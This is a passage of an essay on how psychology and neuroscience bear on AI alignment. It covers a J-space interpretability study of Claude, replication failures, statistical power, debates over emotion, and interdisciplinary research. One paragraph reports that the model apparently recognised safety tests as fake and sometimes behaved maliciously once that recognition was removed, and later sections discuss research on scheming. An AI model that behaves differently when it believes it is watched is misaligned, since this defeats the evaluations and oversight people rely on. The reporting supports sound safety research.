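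Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with information the model could report. Let *h* be the model's activity at some layer, and *h*final its activity at the last layer, which determines the next word. They calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*final/∂*h*

over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions in each. This matrix estimates how a small change at the earlier layer typically affects what the model will say, now or later. Applying *J* to the model's current activity, and then the model's usual final step, gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because an effect in a single text might depend on something peculiar to that text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity that a few of these word patterns can express the *J-space*. It never accounts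 for more than 10% of the variation in activity at a layer.

They tested whether the J-space behaves like a workspace:

- **Report.** Asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude said soccer. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" pattern with "rugby", it said rugby. In a larger test, they divided each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the outside part, which was far larger, did so 5% of the time.
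- **Control.** They told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers, though neither was in the text it wrote. Telling the model to *ignore* a concept made the concept appear more often than not mentioning it at all, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.
- **Selectivity.** While Claude read a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. It then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

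The first result follows partly from the method, because the researchers selected these patterns for their effect on the model's output. The third is more surprising, because a pattern that simply pushed the model towards French should also have affected its writing. The model instead seems to use one representation to answer questions about the language and others to write in it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report a further test that they inspired. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. They compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing an automatic response.

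Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited their comments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They are experts but not neutral, since the study makes their theory look fruitful. They nevertheless list important differences between the brain and language models. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions, while a language model's activity passes through its layers once for each word. In the theory, the workspace also has its own neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model.

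They also looked for *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing change in brain activity when someone becomes aware of a stimulus. Later analyses found that early layers represent both readings of ambiguous evidence and that the J-space quickly settles on one. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The J-space's capacity is also uncertain. It can hold about 25 words at once, but these seem to express around six separate ideas, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Claude did only moderately worse at arithmetic while keeping a concept in mind, so its limits may be much looser than ours.

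The interventions are good evidence that this model, like people, has a small store of information that it can report and reason with, separate from much larger automatic processing. They don't show that it implements this as a brain does, and they don't favour global workspace theory over its rivals, some of which could accommodate the same results. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the further question of whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache think being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, while their critics think this leaves out experience itself.

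The lens may be useful for safety even if the comparison with brains is wrong. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these words sometimes caused the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about how people judge situations described in words are the most likely to transfer to AI systems. Base models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so there is reason to expect some similarity, and CogGym confirms it. Researchers would still have to check each finding on the finished model, especially findings about reasoning errors, which post-training may remove.

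Psychologists' caution about what people say of their own minds is also worth applying to AI models, whose explanations of their own behaviour deserve at least as much suspicion. People often give sincere but false explanations of what they did because they can't observe most of the processing behind it. Claude seems to have a similar division between its processing and what it can report. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

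Findings about people don't carry over to a language model when they depend on something the model lacks. Language models have no hypothalamus, hunger or pain, so results about how these shape human motives don't apply to them unless engineers build in an equivalent. The effects of sleep and anaesthesia don't carry over either. The narrow limit on human working memory also doesn't apply, because a language model can look back at all the text in its context window.

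The comparisons also provide almost no evidence about whether models care about people. In most of CogGym's moral experiments, participants judge what someone else deserves or whether an act is permissible, and a model could answer as people do without caring about anyone. A high score therefore gives little support to proposals that treat human kindness as a precedent for machines. To test these proposals, researchers would need to put a model in situations where it could gain something by harming someone, and use tools like the Jacobian lens to check whether it had detected that the situation was a test.

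## How reliable the findings are

The CogGym researchers repeated 15 published experiments with new participants and got average answers similar to the original ones. Many other findings in psychology and neuroscience have replicated less closely, and a designer who relies on one that is wrong will build the error into the AI system.

### A proposal to check the foundations

In 2017, Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed systematically identifying the results that underpin accounts of human values and replicating them, or repeating them with new data. They wanted to use neuropsychology to give a value-learning machine its first guess about what people value. But replication projects had recently reported very low success rates in several fields. The three researchers thought some scepticism about all research was warranted, since academics in every field face similar incentives.

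Nobody can replicate everything, so they would start with *linchpin results*, findings that much other work depends on. They suggested a wiki-style list that anyone could add a study to. Experts would then debate the entries, either freely or by the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed. In a typical Delphi exercise, experts answer the same questions separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The anonymity keeps a famous professor's reputation from swaying the others, though experts who trained in the same tradition may still converge on the same mistake.

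Importance alone is a poor guide to which findings to replicate first. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) examines the values that can guide this choice when money and researchers' time are limited. Suppose one finding supports ten design decisions but three laboratories have already confirmed it, while another supports four and comes from a single experiment on 20 people. Replicating the second is probably more useful, because the result is more likely to change what designers do.

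Sarma, Hay and Safron also recognised that replication suits only part of the relevant research. It can establish whether an effect occurs, but theorists may accept the same results and still disagree about what they mean. For such disagreements, Sarma and colleagues recommended special issues of journals, workshops and quick rounds of discussion among experts. Their main example was whether emotions are innate. They also mentioned skilled meditators' claims to insight into emotion, and theories that trace human social understanding to infants' long dependence on other people.

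In a follow-up the next year, Sarma and colleagues called a community replication effort the most immediate next step. They had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research, and were collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. The project seems to have produced no replications. Other people have run large replication projects, but they sampled studies from journals rather than from a list of what matters for AI, so their results provide only indirect evidence about the findings designers would use.

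### Repeating published experiments

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from three leading psychology journals. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to comment on their plans, and registered those plans before collecting data. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive result, only 35 (36%) produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

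Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. Simple differences between conditions replicated more often (47%) than interactions (22%), in which one factor changes the effect of another. Surprising results replicated less often. Effects with very strong original evidence (a *p*-value below 0.001) replicated 63% of the time.

The poor record of interactions matters for scalable oversight because many of the most useful claims in that field are about interactions. For example, Recchia and colleagues suggest that reading both sides helps people when the model is wrong, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

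A larger project has since found similar results. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They succeeded with 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted equally. The figure for psychology was also 49%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a typical effect explained about 1% of the variation between people instead of about 6%.

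Anyone who used the original figures to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people. A researcher needs about 120 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but about 780 if the correlation is 0.10.

Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate only positive results, some of which owed their size partly to luck, so one would expect somewhat smaller effects in the replications even if nobody had done anything wrong. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. The results therefore don't show that half of social science is false.

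Some problems arise before anyone collects new data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results of 600 papers by applying the same analysis to the same data. The data had been shared for only 24% of the papers. Of the papers the team could check, a little over half reproduced exactly and nearly three-quarters reproduced at least approximately.

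Newer papers in a leading journal still have this problem. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that the journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams fully reproduced 58% of them starting from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% starting from the raw data. Many of the possible errors occur between these two stages, when researchers exclude participants and construct their variables.

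A finding can replicate perfectly and still be misinterpreted, as Tyner and colleagues and the Open Science Collaboration both point out. For example, Lee and colleagues' first program for detecting deception worked on the brain scans of new people, and would presumably have kept working, even though much of what it detected was selfishness.

### Statistical power

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, using the combined results of 49 meta-analyses as the best available estimates of the true effects. The median power was 21% overall and 8% among studies that compared brain volumes between groups of people.

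Low power obviously causes researchers to miss real effects. It also makes the effects they do report less believable. Let *R* be the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it and α the false-positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is then

(power × *R*) / (power × *R* + α).

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 200 of them are true, so that *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 1 to 4. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will appear to be confirmed. The number of true hypotheses that are also confirmed depends on the studies' statistical power.

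| Power | True hypotheses confirmed | False hypotheses confirmed | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| 21% | 42 | 40 | 51% |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 80% |

At the median power of 21% that Button and colleagues found, then, a positive result would be only slightly more likely to be true than false. The prior odds matter as much as power. If half of the hypotheses tested were true, 81% of the positive findings would be true even at 21% power. Surprising findings have lower prior odds, which is one reason to expect them to replicate less often.

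Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers find. In a study of 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the study can detect it only by overestimating it fourfold.

Power varies widely around the 21% figure, however. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the same 730 studies and found several distinct groups, so a single number cannot describe the whole field. In Button and colleagues' data, nearly half of the studies had power below 20%, but in seven of the meta-analyses the average was above 90%. A designer therefore needs to know the power of the particular study behind a proposal, since distrusting all neuroscience equally would mean rejecting good evidence along with bad.

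### Many analysts and many brains

Brain imaging gives researchers an unusual number of choices, such as how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images and where to draw a region's boundaries. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about which regions would respond to possible gains and losses.

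No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported an effect, and for three others only about 6% did. For each of the remaining five, between a fifth and two-fifths did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team published. The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were more similar than their conclusions, which suggests that publishing complete maps would help.

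Disagreement of this kind does the most damage when researchers can try several analyses and report the one that gives a positive result. With 21% power, if that raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, the share of positive findings that were true would fall from 51% to 26%.

The choice of analysis seems to matter less in social science generally. In a study cited by the Polish news site OKO.press (*Czy naukowcy się mylą?*), 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original investigation.

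Studies that try to explain differences between people by differences between their brains have another problem. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Scott Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how strongly features of the brain correlate with cognitive ability and mental health. Even among the strongest 1% of correlations, most were only slightly above 0.06. The typical study had about 25 participants, but an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small requires about 2,200, and more if the researchers search the whole brain for it.

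Marek and colleagues' result casts doubt on small studies that link brains to character. Carauleanu and colleagues, for example, cite a difference in the anterior insula between extreme altruists and other people as part of the case for self-other overlap. Comparing such unusual groups may reveal larger effects than Marek and colleagues found in the general population, but the comparison should be repeated with many more people. Other kinds of brain imaging can work with few participants. When an experiment compares how one person's brain responds to faces and to houses, each person serves as their own control and the effects are large.

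### From activity to function

Inferring a mental process from brain activity, which neuroscientists call *reverse inference*, is risky because different processes, such as lying and selfishness, can produce similar activity.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack searched a database of imaging experiments for activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. It was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and about 8.5% of those that did not. Seeing it active therefore multiplies the odds that a task involves language by only about 2.3, raising a probability of 50% to 69%.

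Inferences from activity in the anterior insula are even weaker, because the region is active in a large share of all imaging experiments, including many on pain, attention and effort. Combining activity from many regions can strengthen the inference, but researchers still need a control task, as in the experiment on deception.

Some neuroscientists doubt that even perfect recordings would be enough to understand the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s. Engineers understand the chip completely, so they could compare what the methods suggested with how it works. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

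The researchers first disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage or silence part of a brain. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that one of these was specialized for Donkey Kong, when it performs a simple operation that the game's program happens to need. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed, much as some neurons respond to light, but they had no special role in controlling brightness. The methods detected a few real features, including the chip's clock signals, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

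Some methods may work better on brains than on microprocessors. Neurons in one area often do related jobs, and a brain can usually lose one neuron without any visible effect, whereas losing one transistor can stop a chip from working. Neuroscientists also have hypotheses about what a brain area is for, while Jonas and Kording deliberately ignored what engineers know about the chip. Still, the experiment shows that finding a part necessary for a behaviour is weaker evidence about the part's function than it sounds.

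The same caution applies to the circuits that Byrnes relies on. Switching off the periaqueductal gray disrupts play in rats, but that alone does not make it a play centre, just as a transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong merely because the game fails without it. The evidence is stronger for the periaqueductal gray, because Gloveli and colleagues also found neurons there that fired during play and tickling. To show what the region contributes, researchers would need a theory that predicts how play should change when they alter the region's activity in a specific way, not only that play should stop.

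### Innate or constructed emotions

Sarma, Hay and Safron wanted experts to address a controversy about emotion that shows how much can depend on interpretation. Jaak Panksepp held that mammals inherit a small set of emotional systems, each with its own circuits below the cortex. His main evidence was that electrically stimulating particular places deep in an animal's brain can make the animal attack, explore or cry out. Animals will also work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, as if the first felt good and the second felt bad.

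Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to interpret sensations from the body. On her view, a racing heart can become fear in a dark street and excitement at a football match, and no brain circuit is dedicated to either emotion. In 2012, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues combined many imaging studies and found little evidence that any brain region consistently and specifically corresponds to one kind of emotion.

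Panksepp's defenders can answer that fMRI is too coarse to separate small, neighbouring groups of cells in the brainstem. Barrett's defenders can reply that stimulation produces behaviour, and that calling an attack "rage" assumes what is in dispute. A threatened rat may freeze, flee or fight, so it isn't obvious which of these behaviours shows the fear circuit at work. Joseph LeDoux and Daniel Pine take a middle position. They argue that innate circuits produce defensive reactions, but that the conscious feeling of fear depends on other processes, largely in the cortex.

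Repeating the older studies can settle part of this dispute. According to *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Barrett considers some of their methods unreliable, which replication would test. But she also questions how researchers interpreted the results. If the stimulated animal attacks every time, both sides can accept that result and still disagree about what it means. They would make more progress by agreeing in advance on a test for which their theories predict different results.

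A value-learning machine can't wait for them to do so, because the answer affects the guess about human values with which it starts.

| Design choice | If Panksepp is right | If Barrett is right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess about emotions | A few shared systems that vary in strength | Broad feelings, such as pleasant or unpleasant, and learned concepts |
| Evidence from other mammals | Informative about human emotions | Informative about bodily needs, less so about emotions |
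| Most useful data about a person | Behaviour and bodily reactions | Language, culture and personal history |

Sarma and colleagues also divide human values in another way, adding a group for human elaborations of mammalian drives, such as storytelling and gift-giving, but keeping Panksepp's seven systems in the group that all mammals share. If Barrett is right, much of that shared group belongs under culture instead, and the machine can assume far less about a stranger.

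Suppose a household robot is looking after a widow. If it starts from Panksepp's theory of a panic and grief system, which separation activates, it might estimate a 0.8 probability that she will seek company on a given day. If it assumes that mourning depends on concepts it hasn't yet learned from her, it might estimate 0.5. A robot that was certain of the first theory could keep inviting visitors she didn't want.

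The designer could instead give the robot both starting guesses, each with a probability of 50%. If the robot treats the days as independent, each day she seeks company multiplies the odds of the first guess by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After five such days, its probability is 91%. Each day she keeps to herself multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so if she does this for the first three days, the probability falls to 6%.

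Hedging between two guesses protects the robot from the worst consequences of a wrong theory. But Sarma and Hay hoped that a good starting guess would let a machine learn from fewer examples, and a machine that hedges needs more examples than one that starts with the right guess. The robot also wouldn't have settled the scientific dispute, since a widow may seek company either because of an inherited system or because everyone she knows does so after a funeral.

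### What has held up best

Large, simple effects that many laboratories can measure have replicated most reliably, and several of them matter for learning from human choices. In *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues tested 13 psychological effects in 36 groups of participants, totaling more than 6,000 people. Ten replicated, including anchoring and the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, which are both evidence against the assumption that people's errors are random. Two effects of *priming*, in which a subtle cue such as a picture of a flag is supposed to alter people's attitudes, did not replicate.

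The finding that an irrelevant third option influences people's choices is less reliable. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect appeared when they described products with numbers, but mostly vanished when people saw pictures of the options or sampled them. Comparing two long answers is different from reading a table of numbers, so a designer should test whether the effect occurs among raters doing that task before correcting for it.

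Some findings in neuroscience are reliable as observations, but their meaning is disputed. Many laboratories have recorded dopamine neurons responding to unexpected rewards, though researchers disagree about what the signal represents. Similarly, twin studies keep finding that genes contribute to differences in personality and values, but they do not show how.

Findings about the biology of kindness have been less reliable. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money. The result, which seemed to link a single molecule to human cooperation, became famous. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, published a replication with 677 participants and a plan registered in advance. They found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust.

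## Obstacles to work between the fields

A designer who wants to use the research on oxytocin has to know that the famous result failed to replicate, and whether a given alignment proposal depends on that result. A psychologist could tell the designer about the failed replication, and an alignment researcher could say whether the proposal depends on the result. It is hard for the two to work together, partly because they use the same words for different things.

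### The same words with different meanings

In *Three Problems of Interdisciplinarity* (2022), the cognitive scientist Yvan Russell gives the example of "perimortem" (roughly "around death"), which two fields use differently. Forensic anthropologists use it for a bone injury that happened as someone died. In medicine, a perimortem birth is one that takes place as the mother dies. He doubts that an anthropologist and a doctor working together would compare definitions unless something went wrong.

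"Reward", "value" and "alignment" invite the same mistake.

| Word | Neuroscience and psychology | Machine learning | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Something an animal will work for, such as juice | A number that scores what a system has just done | That number or, in some arguments, a goal the system might come to pursue |
| Value | What an option is worth to the chooser, or a lasting ideal such as benevolence | The total reward a system can expect from a situation | What people care about, often after reflection |
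| Alignment | Similarity between two systems' representations | Training a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences | Getting a system to do what people intend |

On the prediction-error account, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, though popular articles often call it the brain's reward signal. When a monkey receives one unit of juice that it fully expected, the reward is 1 and the error is 0. An engineer who took the popular description literally and used the dopamine signal as a machine's reward would give the machine no reward for doing what it had learned to do well.

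Sotala deliberately used both meanings of "value" when he proposed that human values work like the value functions of reinforcement learning. This hypothesis could be false, but a reader who thought the word had only one meaning might take it as true by definition. Twin studies of values use the word in a third sense, because they measure how people describe themselves on a questionnaire. McKinlay and colleagues found that the meaning of "alignment" varies even within alignment research.

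### Concepts that don't translate

Sometimes researchers in one field have no word for what researchers in another want to discuss. Richard Ngo (2026), who used to work at OpenAI, describes this problem between alignment researchers and machine-learning (ML) researchers in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He uses "ontology" to mean a field's basic concepts for describing its subject. He argues that alignment researchers paid too much attention to the ML ontology and gained little by restating their ideas in its terms.

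ML researchers used to think of an AI's goal as something its programmers set with a reward function, so the idea of giving it an instruction in English made little sense to them. The idea of *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, made little sense to them either. Language models have since made both ideas familiar. Ngo therefore thinks the alignment ontology prevailed because it describes these models better, and that earlier attempts to translate alignment ideas into ML terms mostly wasted time or caused confusion. One example is "goal misgeneralisation", the term for a system learning the wrong goal from its training. The term makes this sound like a standard ML problem, but it suggests that there is one correct way to generalise. Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that nobody has defined what that would be.

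He also now thinks less of his paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which tried to explain alignment to ML researchers. He is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", because expressing it in ML terms seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. He accepts that ML researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, but he would rather develop new concepts separately until they can replace the old ones.

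The essay relies on Ngo's own experience, and he calls it rough reflections. Whoever translates a concept sees the effort it takes but may never meet the readers who benefit. One of his examples also shows that talking to outsiders can work. Ngo thinks OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever moved into alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it at the company.

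One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* agreed that OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, had deliberately framed alignment in ML terms to attract ML researchers, and that this hadn't worked. The commenter also criticised an alternative that Ngo admires, which explains language models by the personas, or characters, they can adopt, calling it unfalsifiable and doubting that it had produced anything of value. Another commenter replied that the idea had probably helped to guide research on why narrow training, such as training on insecure code, can make a model misbehave more generally.

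Ngo also thinks alignment researchers now have muddled concepts of their own, including "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A commenter replied that researchers don't treat scheming as all-or-nothing, and that experiments can't wait for a scientific understanding of honesty. This is a good reply, because scientists often have to investigate something before they can define it well. For example, neuroscientists learned a lot about dopamine neurons while still disagreeing about what the neurons signal.

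Ngo's argument applies less well to cognitive scientists, who already study goals, beliefs and deception. They can assess the evidence for scheming without first having it expressed as a reward function. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and it urges researchers on scheming to avoid these mistakes. Ngo would agree that the concept of scheming needs work, but his advice to protect new ideas from early criticism would have been bad advice for the ape researchers.

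In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out that a test designed for people can credit an AI system with abilities it lacks or miss abilities it has. Researchers who study animal minds have dealt with this problem for decades. A dog that ignores its reflection, for instance, may just rely more on smell than on sight. Methods for ruling out such explanations could help alignment researchers without either field having to adopt the other's ontology.

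Some parts of cognitive science are much harder to bring into alignment research. Another commenter on Ngo's essay has tried to apply "4E" cognitive science to alignment. On this view, thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, meaning it depends on the thinker's body, surroundings, actions and tools. The commenter found that people with the technical skills to use these ideas considered them foreign, while people who understood the ideas lacked the technical training to develop them. Some of the commenter's projects stopped because they had no audience.

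It might help to translate one claim at a time. A paper quoted in the same discussion separates embodied cognition into six claims. It finds at least some truth in the claim that people offload mental work onto their environment, but calls the claim that the environment is part of the mind "deeply problematic". Researchers could test the offloading claim on people who check an AI's answers with another AI's help, without accepting the rest of 4E.

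### Expertise and who benefits

Researchers from different fields may understand each other's terms but still be unable to judge each other's work. Russell calls this the problem of expertise. He enjoyed and learned from a food-science paper about mangoes, but he couldn't have reviewed it because he didn't know the field's debates or which of its methods were sound. Similarly, an alignment researcher can learn Falconer's formula in an afternoon without knowing which twin studies to trust.

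One supporter of applying many theories to each alignment proposal listed the relevant disciplines, which range from neuroscience to control theory and cryptography. He guessed, without doing a survey, that fewer than ten people in AI safety deeply understood the leading theories in most of them. That standard is extremely high. He accepts that nobody can keep up with more than a handful of these disciplines, so he recommends teams. It would be more useful to know how many projects rely on a theory that nobody on the team understands well.

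Russell suggests that teams include a "translator". On a scale from 0 to 1, one scientist might have 0.9 expertise in psychology and almost none in machine learning, and a colleague the reverse. A translator with 0.4 in each knows enough to explain them to each other, but probably couldn't catch a specialist's serious mistake, so the team would still need outside reviewers from both fields. Translators between cognitive science and alignment also seem scarce. Konstantinos Voudouris and Christopher Summerfield, who led the two papers on animal research, both work at the UK AI Security Institute and are two of the five organisers of the 2026 workshop.

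The remaining problem Russell describes is *service*, meaning that usually only one of the fields benefits. He judged this to be true of seven of the eight interdisciplinary papers he examined, though four of the eight were his own and he admits that the sample is tiny and biased. One of the eight was a study of chimpanzees' social behaviour by primatologists and computer scientists, which in his view contributed nothing to computer science. Service can harm the careers of researchers whose field doesn't benefit, since they may get no publication that their colleagues respect.

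The same could happen to a psychologist who measures how often people catch a chatbot's mistakes. The result might be valuable to an AI developer, but a psychology journal could reject it for adding nothing to theories of judgement. Some studies would be useful to both fields. For example, an experiment could test whether framing affects how people rate long answers. Developers would learn how far to trust such ratings, and psychologists would learn whether a well-known effect extends to a new kind of task.

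### Choosing between rival theories

An outsider also has to decide which of a field's theories to use. For example, reinforcement learning and active inference both describe how agents choose actions, but they explain wanting differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to pursue from its rewards. Active inference treats a want as a kind of prediction. The agent expects to observe some things more than others and acts to make those expectations come true.

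This difference doesn't always affect what the agent does. Suppose an active-inference agent expects sweet drinks with probability 0.9 and bitter ones with probability 0.1. Outcomes are scored by the logarithms of these probabilities, so sweet drinks score ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher. A reinforcement learner that receives 2.2 more units of reward for sweet drinks will prefer them just as strongly. The two agents can behave differently when an action provides information, because active inference includes a bonus for reducing uncertainty, whereas a basic reinforcement learner values information only if it leads to more reward. But engineers can add a curiosity bonus to reinforcement learning too.

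People can therefore easily read too much into an experiment that fits one of the theories. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and an unpredictable one when they missed, and their rallies grew longer. The same supporter of using many theories took this as showing that living systems have to minimise surprise, but the result also fits reinforcement learning if the unpredictable signal acted as a punishment.

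Asking one expert may not settle the matter. Russell quotes the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who observed that scientists studying the origin of life favour models that feature their own specialty. Organic chemists see a problem in organic chemistry, for example, while geochemists look to rocks. An alignment researcher who consults one neuroscientist may likewise end up with that neuroscientist's favourite theory. A safer approach would be to ask supporters of each theory what they would change about the proposed AI system. If they recommend the same design, the researcher doesn't have to choose between the theories.

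### Forums and journals

Alignment researchers publish many of their ideas on internet forums, and cognitive scientists publish most of theirs in journals. Forums are much faster. Ngo received a substantive comment about three hours after posting his essay, while Russell's article was published nearly five months after submission.

Forum review depends on who happens to read the post. A dopamine expert may never see a post about dopamine and has no duty to correct it. A journal editor looks for suitable reviewers, though the replication projects show how much reviewers can miss. Journals and conferences can also be reluctant to publish speculative work. According to one reader's account, reviewers liked Ngo's paper on deep learning, but the chair who made the final decision rejected it as too speculative.

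Writing forum posts also does little for an academic career, but journal articles may come out too late to influence a fast-moving debate. PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs scientists from other fields with mentors in alignment, encountered this problem in 2022, its first year. Its organisers suspect that academic incentives led some fellows to aim for papers instead of forum posts. This meant that fewer results came out during the fellowship, and other researchers had to wait to criticise the rest.

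Ideas can still move from forums into academic science. Byrnes developed his theory of the learning and steering subsystems largely in forum posts, and Chen and Macosko used it in their preprint on brain cells. Fellows could benefit from both venues by posting an early draft on a forum for comment and then submitting a revised version to a journal.

### Whether brain research speeds up AI

Some fellows had another reason not to publish: their results might be dangerous. Research on the brain could help engineers make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, aim to improve capabilities. Their report came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. In their view, current AI can't interact with the physical world, learns in ways that make it brittle, and uses too much energy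 and data. They propose using principles from neuroscience to fix these weaknesses. A less brittle system might also be safer, but a system that needed much less data would be easier for careless or malicious people to build.

Berg, who works at AE Studio, concedes that his company's research has this "double-edged sword quality". The company wants to develop devices that connect brains to computers, partly so that AI systems can learn from brain signals what people intend. Berg accepts that a system could use the same signals to manipulate people, and that the devices could make malicious people more competent. He replies that so many people are already working to make AI more capable that AE Studio's accidental contribution would be negligible, and he expects the benefits for alignment to outweigh it.

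This reply works if the research would add one more small improvement to thousands of others, but not if it would supply an important idea that everyone else is missing. Berg himself pointed out that an earlier call for NeuroAI had 27 authors, including Meta's chief AI scientist and researchers at DeepMind, who could turn AI research towards the brain. They could also have quickly used a discovery about how the brain learns.

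The danger of advancing AI capabilities depends on what researchers study. If Byrnes is right that the brain has separate learning and steering subsystems, discoveries about the learning subsystem would mainly help engineers make AI more capable, while discoveries about the steering subsystem would mainly help them choose its motives. Studies of how people judge AI systems' answers seem less likely to improve capabilities, although a developer could use them to make a system more persuasive.

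In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, most respondents doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. Most also disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. These opinions may not be typical of the field. One critic suspected that the respondents were mostly people less involved in it. Berg answered that about 80% had funding for their alignment work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that they included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most of them were therefore probably not casual observers, but these facts don't show how senior they were. Pessimism about current research is a reason to try many alternatives, and neuroscience is only one of them.

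### Fellowships, workshops and grants

The PIBBSS fellowship is the most sustained attempt to train people to translate between the fields. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation that runs the fellowship is now called Principles of Intelligence. Each fellow spends about three months on a project, usually with a mentor. The fellowship has more than 73 alumni, and the organisation plans to hold the next one in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

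Most of the evidence about the fellowship's results comes from its organisers. They judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress, and that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of the 20. Eight of the ten mentors who completed a survey considered taking part at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers were less satisfied with how well fellows connected their fields to AI systems built with current methods. They concluded that making these connections would require new concepts, and that the fellows needed to know more about machine learning than the fellowship taught them.

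*Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's account of the 2023 fellowship, quotes a fellow who learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of artificial networks, and that some might not be useful there at all. Knowing this could save others from trying the same methods.

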